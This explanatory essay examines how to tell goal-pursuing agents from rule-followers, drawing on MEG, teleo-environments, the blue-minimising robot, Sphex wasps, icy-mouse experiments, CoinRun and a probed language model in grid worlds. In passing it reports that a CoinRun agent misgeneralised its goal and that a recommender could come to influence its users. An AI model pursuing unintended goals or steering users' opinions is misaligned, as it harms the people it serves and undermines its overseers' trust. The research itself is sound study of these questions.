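In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing left or right with equal probability gives ln(1/2), or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats.

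For the wall robot we need a goal with a deadline, such as being in cell 4 after four moves from cell 0. There are 16 possible sequences of four moves, and only "forward" four times succeeds. Any policy certain to succeed therefore predicts every move with certainty, and

MEG = 4 × (ln 1 − ln(1/2)) = 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77 nats

MacDermott and colleagues prove that this value is the maximum for four decisions with two options each. It also equals the robot's score of 4 bits on Yudkowsky's measure when the default was a coin toss.

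If the robot has six moves instead, 22 of the 64 possible sequences contain at least four forward moves and so succeed. The most random policy that always succeeds gives each of these a probability of 1/22. MEG falls to ln(64/22), or about 1.07 nats, although the robot behaves as before. A goal that is easy to reach by accident provides less evidence of goal-directedness.

The same thing happened in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a corner without the wind blowing it off a cliff. As MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four, the MEG of the optimal policies went from 37.8 to 21.4, then 16.8, then 18.9. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. With that function, MEG stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest target squares and so still fitted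 a narrow goal.

### Full marks for standing still

By this measure, a robot that always stays is as goal-directed as one that drives to the wall. Only one of the 16 four-move sequences leaves it in cell 0, so its MEG for the goal of being in cell 0 is also 2.77 nats. Its MEG for getting as far forward as possible is 2.77 nats too, because no robot could do worse at that goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out this second oddity and justify it by saying that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. They suggest making MEG negative for policies that do worse than chance.

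The first oddity matters more for Flint, since a robot with a fixed rule to stay was the clearest example of an agent without a goal. But MEG compares the goal only with coin tossing. The rule "always stay" also predicts all four moves with certainty, so it beats chance by the same 2.77 nats. A high MEG therefore doesn't show that the goal predicts the robot's moves better than the rule does.

MEG also depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every policy maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by usually leaving actions out. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be uninformative. The robot that always stays still gets the maximum score when actions are left out,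 because its position reveals its actions.

### Every system has a goal reading

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which goals and beliefs one could consistently attribute to a system, rather than which description predicts better. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) similarly checks whether one could read a system's internal states as beliefs on which the system acts optimally.

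In McGregor and colleagues' framework, an attribution consists of an imaginary world, called a *teleo-environment*, that receives the system's actions and returns its observations. At each step, this world may also produce a success signal, which the system never sees. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success. The imaginary world represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and it needn't resemble the real one.

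Every policy has at least one such reading, if only a trivial one in which success never depends on what the system does. McGregor and colleagues also show that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, they construct a teleo-environment that makes success impossible after a single departure from the policy, much as the utility function U did. A policy that chooses at random can't be the only optimal one because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, which must all do equally well if the mixture is optimal. The full proofs are in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

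The framework of McGregor and colleagues gives an odd result about how the attributed beliefs should change. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. At the first step it either succeeds and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y. The rooms look the same to it. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. Even if the system is in X 90% of the time, it should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded and its choice matters only in Y. An observer who saw it choose B might conclude that it believed it was in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating *value-laden filtering*, in which the system acts as if it had learned that it hasn't succeeded yet. An observer can't separate what a system believes from what it wants by watching its behaviour alone.

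McGregor and colleagues present the result about deterministic policies as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues. If every deterministic system is optimal for some goal, no feature of behaviour distinguishes goal-seekers. Orseau and colleagues have a reasonable answer, because they never claimed that goal-seekers do things devices can't. They limit the set of goals, or treat complicated goals as improbable, and then ask which description does better. A description of a world in which the wall robot must follow its table to have any chance of success has to include the whole table, so it is no shorter than the rule. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework provides no way to tell which attributions are better or more natural, and call this a crucial missing component.

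They suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can compute or remember. For example, a reactive version of the wall robot, which has no memory, might have the goal of being in cell 2 after four moves from cell 0. No deterministic version can achieve this, because the sensor reads the same in every cell before the wall. Tossing a coin at each step succeeds 6 times in 16, and no other memoryless policy using this sensor does better. Random movement can therefore be the only optimal policy for a goal among robots without memory. An observer who ignored this limit would say that the robot had no goal.

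### Is there anything to measure?

If the result depends on the list of goals, the choice of variables and the limits the observer takes into account, these methods may not measure anything in the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness records how well a formal model fits a system, and reveals no underlying property of the system.

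Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases against MEG are weak. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none. In another, the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every policy earns the same utility in both cases, so the most random policy is a coin toss and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but only in the sense that MEG doesn't count any of them as directed at it.

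Their argument about detail is much stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it might or might not settle for cheese it could eat only tomorrow. One can always add another condition to a goal, and the old observations may fit the longer version equally well. The same problem arises with the wall robot, whose ordinary run fits the goals of being in cell 4, touching any wall, and having its front bumper against a wall. A measure that compares goals with chance gives no reason to prefer one of these.

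They add that the usual models contain a single agent. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A goal might then be real but take too much computation to find.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of weights can realise the same goal, so goals have no single signature. The experiment supports this only weakly. The weights determine everything a network does, so presumably one could still have told the two groups apart by giving the networks some examples to sort. As Rajcic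 and Søgaard acknowledge, the classifiers may just have been the wrong method for finding the difference.

They accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings, provided that people state their assumptions. They also recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations.

### Agency and reference frames

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* reaches a broader conclusion using Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency. It splits the definition into four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its inputs. Judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, these four choices make up a *reference frame*.

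Identifying the source of an action depends on which causal variables the modeller chooses to include. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents finds one in the story of the mouse and the cheese if the modeller labels certain variables as mechanisms, but finds none if the modeller writes down essentially the same causal model without them.

Whether something adapts depends on what we choose to count as a change in behaviour. The wall robot adapts if switching from "forward" to "stay" counts, but not if only a change to its two-row table counts, because the table never changes.

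We need a principle to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. Without one, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Preferring simple goals, or goals that help with prediction, might exclude these cases, but someone has to choose which principle to use.

The argument is informal, and the paper leaves a precise definition of a frame and a proof to later work. It calls the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Some frames are much more useful than others, and the paper itself suggests that one might choose between them by how well they predict or explain.

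Dennett would probably accept the dependence on a point of view but deny that it makes goals unreal. He holds that belief is an objective phenomenon, though one can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance and confirm it only by how well the stance works. In a passage quoted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes of patterns in human affairs that survive all sorts of physical disturbance. Someone who tracked every particle but never thought of beliefs and desires would be amazed when a prediction based on beliefs and desires came true.

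The grid world supports him up to a point. The observer chooses the rules, the goals and the weights, but not the scores. Anyone who makes the same choices will get 20.09 and 45.55 for the triangle at the walls. Whether a particular goal predicts a particular run is a fact about the run. But no observer can get a list of goals to try from the data alone.

### What this does to the claim that some agents have no goal

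An observer using one list of goals would conclude that the wall robot is probably a device, while an observer using another list would conclude that it is probably a goal-seeker. If only such comparisons decide whether something has a goal, then nobody can say without qualification that the robot has no goal, because that claim is as relative to an observer as the claim that it has one.

People who hold that every agent has a goal face an equal problem. They can always find a goal that fits the robot's behaviour, but on this view that doesn't show the robot has it. They would have to show that the goal describes the behaviour better than the rule does, and they can hardly do that for a machine that follows a two-row table.

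Some facts about the robot don't depend on the stance an observer takes. If having a goal means representing and comparing outcomes, as it does for Hubinger and colleagues, the version with one logic gate has no goal.

Flint's own claim is more defensible than the unqualified one, because it concerns what someone has to assume in order to use the agent frame. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* lists the boundary and the principle for recognising goals as separate parts of the reference frame, so one can settle the first and leave the second open. The result wouldn't count as an agent in that paper, which makes a goal one of the conditions of agency. But Orseau and colleagues work this way. They draw the boundary and record the inputs and outputs before they consider any goal, and they end up describing the triangle that turns at walls with a rule.

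## What experiment separates a rule-follower from a goal-pursuer?

In the wall robot's ordinary corridor, the goal of being in cell 4 and the two-row rule predict the same moves. To tell them apart, an observer has to change the robot's world, for example by putting a barrier in cell 2.

People have tried to distinguish rule-followers from goal-pursuers using imaginary robots, real wasps and trained neural networks. The results are harder to interpret than they look, because a goal-pursuer can fail the test through ignorance and a rule-follower can pass it by following a longer rule.

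### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera across the scene and averages the colour of the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires at the part of the scene that looked blue, and moves on. Someone watching it destroy one blue object after another would probably conclude that it was trying to rid the world of blue.

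Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time it enters, the robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, with no effect. A machine with the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector. In a second test, someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so that yellow things look blue. The robot neither resists nor corrects for the lens, and it starts shooting yellow objects.

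Ignorance might explain both failures, so he gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how holograms work. The robot still fires at the hologram, because the program that controls the laser takes no input from the module. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He says that crediting it with a more complicated goal, with exceptions for holograms and lenses, would be like overfitting a curve. If a government department built the robot to fight terrorists in blue uniforms, the department may have had the goal of destroying blue things, but he thinks it is a mistake to attribute that goal to the code as well.

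### What the readers objected to

One reader replied that pointing to a machine's program doesn't disprove that it has a goal, any more than pointing out that it is made of atoms does. In control theory, a control system acts to keep a quantity close to a set value. The reader argued that for this robot the quantity is the number of blue objects, the set value is zero, and firing the laser reduces the difference. The robot would fail against a blue object that no laser could damage, but it would still be a control system. On this view, the robot has a goal without being aware of it.

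Alexander answered that nothing in the program corresponds to the number of blue objects. He added that a real goal would be stable. A robot that aimed to kill terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, whereas the blue-minimising robot would let anyone change its program. This second requirement seems too strong, because a chess program compares outcomes and plays to win but does nothing to stop its owner from deleting it.

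The same reader also described an experiment in which a candle placed near a thermostat's sensor keeps the temperature there the same while the rest of the room gets colder. This shows that the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, not the temperature of the room, which nobody could have learned by watching it on an ordinary day. With the colour-inverting lens, the robot similarly goes on removing whatever looks blue to its camera. But the goal "see less blue" doesn't fit the robot either, because, as other readers pointed out, a machine with that goal might do best to disable its own camera.

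A third suggestion was that the robot prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Someone then proposed putting a blue-tinted mirror in front of it, so that it would shoot itself and lose its ability to shoot. A defender replied that a destroyed robot wouldn't see any blue, so it wouldn't be seeing blue without shooting. A revised version of the thought experiment made the camera indestructible but not the gun. The robot would still fire at the mirror and would then spend its time looking at blue things it couldn't shoot. The defender gave up. As with the wall robot, each proposed goal failed once someone thought of another change to the world.

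A reader called Wei Dai raised a more serious problem for the hologram test. A second robot could represent the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predict that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and choose the action that leaves the fewest blue cells. This robot compares outcomes, but it would also fire at the hologram, because its model doesn't include projectors. The test therefore can't distinguish a robot that follows a rule from one that pursues a goal with a poor model of the world. The wall robot with a map raised the same difficulty when it stopped at the barrier.

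Another reader said that the original robot doesn't base its decisions on how they would affect the future. This suggests a better experiment, in which someone changes the laser so that it paints things blue instead of destroying them. If someone also corrected the prediction stored in Wei Dai's robot, it would stop firing at blue things, because it would no longer predict that doing so reduces the amount of blue. The original robot stores no prediction to correct, so it would keep firing.

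### The wasp that goes back for another look

The story of the blue-minimising robot resembles one that cognitive scientists often tell about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the story she never learns, and one experimenter moved the cricket forty times without her pulling it straight in. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

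*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that one wasp repeated its inspection forty times. But Fabre also tested wasps of the same species from another colony, and after two or three trials they began to drag the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on several days, and she repeated the inspection at most seven times before taking her prey straight down. Dennett and Hofstadter both relied on a version by an engineer named Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' result even though one of the books he listed as a reference gives it immediately after Fabre's.

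The most careful test that Keijzer found is a 1985 study by Jane Brockmann. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to as many as fifteen places around the burrow:

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| repeated the inspection all fifteen times | 12 |
| pulled the prey straight in at some point | 10 |
| gave up searching for the prey | 5 |
| didn't finish for other reasons | 4 |

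So endless repetition happens, but it is far from universal. It is also weaker evidence of a rule than the story suggests, because the repeated visit may be useful. The biologist Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps go inside to turn round, so that they come out facing the prey and can drag it in. Brockmann thought the routine was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. If she is right, skipping the visit may not be better even after the cricket has been moved, and a wasp that pursued her goal very well might also repeat it.

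The wasps that changed their behaviour don't prove that wasps pursue goals, either. Williams's robot also tries something new after repeated failure, but it does so by counting the steps it has spent against an object and then backing away, without comparing outcomes. A wasp could have a similar counter. Teschner's wasp number 91 is more impressive. Her burrow was on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough as she turned round at the entrance. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, held it back with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. She had found a new way to get the caterpillar into the burrow when the usual way failed. But this is a single observation, and a more complicated rule could still account for it.

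To get a clearer answer, an experimenter needs to change the situation so that a different action better serves the system's supposed goal, and give the system a chance to find that out.

### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds both requirements into its definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This is narrower than Flint's sense of "agent", which a fixed two-row table satisfies. One of the paper's examples is a company that sets a price to maximise its profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the company knew this, it would probably charge a different amount. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is also optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

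Unlike measures that only score observed behaviour, this definition depends on what the system would do in circumstances that may never occur. "Policy" here means the system's rule for a single round of a task, not for its whole history, so an animal that learns from one round to the next changes its policy.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it goes the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it.

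If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

It should therefore choose right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should choose left. The experimenter could also alter the ice instead of the cheese, so that the mouse usually goes the opposite way from the one it chose. That should also make it switch.

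| Cheese on the right (q) | Mouse goes where it chose (p) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

In general, the advantage of choosing right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is better when p and q are both above a half or both below it, left is better when one is above and the other below, and the choice doesn't matter if either is exactly a half. The last row of the table shows how an experiment can go wrong. Moving q from 0.9 to 0.6 is a large change, but right is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps choosing right has given no evidence that it follows a rule.

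The mouse also has to be able to discover the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting the mouse in the same three squares many times, keeping the new probability fixed, and recording its choices once it has stopped learning. Moving the cheese in a single round after the mouse has settled into a habit is a different test, because a mouse that can learn only from earlier rounds cannot adapt to a surprise in the current one. The hologram and the displaced cricket were surprises of this kind, at least at first.

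### What the mouse is adapting for

Adaptation alone isn't enough to show that a system pursues a goal. A metal rod lengthens in hot weather, but nobody would say that it does so to achieve something. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a check in which the experimenter cuts the link between the system's choice and everything that follows from it. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, it would have no reason to choose differently when the cheese moved, and it should stop responding. The rod would still expand in the heat even if nothing depended on its length.

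A similar test separates what the mouse wants from what it uses only as a means. If its chance of finding cheese no longer depends on where it stands, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into a procedure that changes one part of a system at a time, holds the others fixed and records what responds. They prove that it correctly identifies a system's decisions and the goals behind them, given five assumptions, one of which is that every agent responds to each change with the best policy available. Real animals don't do this, and a mouse that learned too slowly could look like a rule-follower. The procedure can also miscount agents, because it treats a person and a robot working towards a shared goal as one.

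The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model contains the mouse's choice and position but not the cheese, the procedure labels the position as the mouse's goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and call the choice of variables a frame. The observer therefore still has a part in attributing goals, but experiments limit it, because an observer who has chosen the variables can still be wrong about what will happen.

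The test can reveal aims that a designer didn't intend. Researchers had proposed training a content recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But engineers often build such models from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people began to react differently, the records would change, which would change the predicted clicks and eventually the recommendations. The recommendations would therefore adapt to how they influence people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence.

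### Including the designer

Under this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but it is one when taken together with the process that created it. Suppose someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will still switch it on when the room is cold, as Levine's did with the air conditioner. But if the designers had known what the heater would do, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together adapt to the change.

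Trained policies are similar. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually train a network and then freeze its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If its actions later have different effects, the frozen network still computes the same function, although retraining it in the new conditions would have produced a different one. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

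One problem is that almost anything designed can pass if it is grouped with its maker. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would make wider caps, so a bottle cap passes together with its manufacturer, even though the cap alone is as inert as the rock in the pipe. Alexander would presumably say that the goal belongs to the manufacturer. He and Kenton and colleagues could agree about how a cap or a thermostat will behave and disagree only about whether it is helpful to group it with its maker.

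Which grouping is helpful depends on what someone wants to predict. Someone predicting what a thermostat will do tonight should consider it alone, because its designer won't be there to repair it, but should include the designer when predicting what next year's model will do. The same applies to a trained network and its training process, except that if the network keeps learning while people use it, the training process also affects what it does tonight.

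### Swapping the wall robot's commands

To apply the test to the wall robot, suppose an engineer swaps the effects of its two commands. "Forward" now leaves it where it is, and "stay" moves it one cell forward, except in cell 4, where the wall still blocks it. If the robot's goal is to be in cell 4, it should now give the command "stay" until it gets there.

The version with one logic gate commands "forward" in cell 0, doesn't move, and repeats this forever. With the discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step in cell 4, it gets 0 out of a possible 6.56. No amount of experience changes this, so the gate alone fails the test. The latching robot fails the same way, because its sensor never comes on and its stored bit never changes.

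The result changes if we include the engineer, because the engineer and the robot together pass. An engineer who wanted the robot to reach the wall and knew about the swap would fit a new gate that gives "stay" while the sensor is off. This could be the reversed table, which was useless in the ordinary corridor.

The version with a map is harder to classify. If nobody updates its predictions of where each command leads, it behaves exactly like the gate and fails, even though Hubinger and colleagues would call it an optimiser. If the engineer corrects them, it calculates that "stay" is now better and drives to the wall. Correcting the map differs from replacing the gate, although one might object that both are just reprogramming. The engineer correcting the map only has to state what the commands now do, and the program calculates which to use, whereas replacing the gate requires the engineer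 to work out the right command first.

A robot can also correct its own map if it has a sensor that reads the cell number and it records how far each command last moved it. In cell 0 it tries "forward" and doesn't move. According to its records, neither command now moves it, so its rule for ties selects "stay", which unexpectedly takes it to cell 1. From then on it uses "stay" and reaches cell 4 after five steps instead of four.

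| What is under test | Behaviour after the swap, from cell 0 | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|
| logic gate | stays in cell 0 for ever | no |
| logic gate and its engineer | reaches cell 4 in four steps with a new gate | yes |
| map that nobody updates | stays in cell 0 for ever | no |
| map that the engineer corrects | reaches cell 4 in four steps | yes |
| map that the robot corrects itself | reaches cell 4 in five steps | yes |

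All of the robots in the table are agents in Flint's sense, and they all behaved the same before the swap, so a recording of that behaviour couldn't separate them. The experiment separates some of them, but it doesn't separate the robot with the gate from the robot with the map that nobody updates, although only the robot with the map compares outcomes.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Nobody can simply read a trained neural network's program and see whether it contains a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach, the agent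 generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained was still good at getting past enemies and obstacles, but it had learned to go to the wrong place. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, a term that implies the agent had a goal, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

The experiment doesn't show that the agent was trying to get to the end of the level. That goal fits what happened, but so does the rule "move right, and jump when something is in the way". The two would predict different behaviour in a level whose end was on the left, or one where the character had to go back left before reaching the end. Moving the coin can't distinguish between them, because neither involves the coin, but it does rule out the hypothesis that the agent was reliably pursuing the coin. The hologram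 similarly ruled out the hypothesis that the robot was reducing the amount of blue in the world with a full understanding of its situation.

Bennett's unity condition gives some support to attributing a goal, because getting past different enemies and obstacles takes different moves, and "it does what gets it to the end" covers them all. But a rule about moving right and jumping covers many of the same moves, and it may be simple enough to make the goal unnecessary.

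A success rate can also be misleading without a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time. This is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin, because a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time, and a character running through a level often comes across the coin by accident. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may have gained the remaining 3.63 percentage points just by being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. A different agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards, went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

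The training process fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent better than the trained network does, because it produces a different policy if the coin's position changes during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the original experiment and then varies where the coin can appear during training. When the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the trained agent could find coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues also found that more varied training made the error less common. When the coin was always at the end, the agent got the same reward whether it was learning to find the coin or to reach the wall, so its training favoured neither.

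### A language model in a grid world

A language model's weights are usually frozen when people use it, but unlike the CoinRun agent, it can read a description of its situation, so an experimenter can tell it about a change without retraining it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, by asking it to reach a goal square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time from up, down, left and right. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, and from completely open to mazes. For each combination of size and wall density, they used ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

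On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were the best available on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Without walls it made no mistakes, but in the mazes only 66.6% of its moves were optimal. The mazes may have been too hard for the model, so these mistakes don't necessarily show that it was less goal-directed. Arghal and colleagues report that Everitt and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 by measuring goal-directedness relative to a model's capabilities. In that work, goal-directedness in language models was measurably different from performance and was consistent across tasks.

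Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model followed a rule like CoinRun's "move right" by reflecting, rotating or transposing each grid, or swapping the start with the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same, but a model biased towards one direction would do worse on some of them. The researchers found no statistically significant differences in performance, so a fixed preference for a direction can't explain the model's success, though a more general rule for finding a route could.

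They then added a key and a locked door, and explained in the prompt what both did. When the door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key and got through in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, it collected the key in only 17% of runs. This is close to the mouse test, because fetching the key is useful in one grid and not in the other, and the model mostly adapted. But the door is visible in the text, so a rule such as "if there is a door, fetch the key first" would also account for the difference. If the model still reached the goal after the prompt swapped the meanings of "up" and "down", that would be harder to explain with such a rule, but they don't report this test.

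The 17% also needs explaining, since a system that aimed only to reach the goal would have no reason to detour for a useless key. In these grids, 75% of the non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% of runs without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. If so, the model adapted to what the key was for but also had a habit of fetching keys, so classifying it simply as a rule-follower or a goal-pursuer would be misleading.

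### Looking for the model's map

Wei Dai's version of the blue-minimising robot made choices that would have been right if its representation of the world had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues asked whether the language model's mistakes had a similar explanation. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict each grid cell's contents from the language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing the text. The probe predicted roughly 70% of cells correctly. It often spread its predictions for the positions of the model and the goal across neighbouring cells, but the position it rated most likely was on average less than two cells from the true one, even on the largest grids.

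They then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the mistakes.

The evidence for this is mixed. Two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal, so some wrong moves would count as optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. More importantly, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded map, while about 87% were optimal on the real grid. If the model were choosing its moves from the map that the probe recovered, that map should predict them better than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map did worse because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps fitted more of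 the moves than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

The model also showed signs of planning. Just before it gave its first move, another probe could predict that move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model started reasoning about the grid, a probe could predict the first five moves exactly in 7.3% of runs, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. So the model's activations contained some information about its moves several steps ahead.

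A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Arghal and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe had found the map didn't change the model's choices, so they haven't yet shown that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

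## Does doing well in many environments require optimisation?

Someone could accept that the wall robot is an agent without a goal and still think this hardly matters, because the robot does one thing in one corridor and gets stuck if someone puts a barrier in cell 2. If only optimisers can do well in many different environments, then agents without goals are all limited, and anyone dealing with a competent machine can safely assume that it has a goal. Whether only optimisers can do this depends partly on how much an agent can achieve by following rules.

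### How fielders catch a ball

A fielder usually reaches a high ball in time to catch it, although the ball's path depends on its speed, its angle and the wind. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins wrote that someone who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations.

A fielder can manage with much less. Suppose the ball is coming straight towards them. The tangent of the angle at which they look up is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from them. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that, without air resistance, this tangent grows at a steady rate if the fielder is standing where the ball will land, or is running at the constant speed that will get them there in time. Its growth speeds up if the ball will pass over their head and slows down if it will fall short. The fielder can therefore follow one rule, which is to run back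 when the growth speeds up and forward when it slows down.

For example, take a ball hit with an upward speed of 20 metres per second and a forward speed of 15. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared, it lands after four seconds, 60 metres away. A fielder who stands still sees the tangent change like this:

| Fielder's distance | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | What to do |
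|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 | run back |
| 60 metres | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | stay |
| 70 metres | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 | run forward |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised a simpler version, the *gaze heuristic*, for a ball that is already high in the air. The fielder looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant.

Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes tested the tangent rule in *Do fielders know where to go to catch the ball or only how to get there?* (1996). They filmed skilled fielders running backwards or forwards to catch balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent growing at a nearly constant rate. They arrived at about the same time as the ball, although someone who had worked out the landing point could have run straight there and waited. In 2004, Dennis Shaffer and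 colleagues attached cameras to dogs and found that they seem to use a related rule to catch frisbees.

The rule doesn't require the fielder to know where or when the ball will land. It works in wind because the fielder keeps correcting course. The fielder and the ball are an optimising system by Flint's convergence definition, since they end up together from many starting points and after many disturbances. But the rule contains no search, so a machine that ran only this rule wouldn't be an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

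The fielder's rule also applies to only one kind of problem. If a fence stands between the fielder and the landing point, someone who follows only the rule will run into it. A real fielder would go round the fence or give up, and would need something besides the rule to decide which.

### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that intelligent behaviour in general might need no central model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation* as proposing that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops between perception and action.

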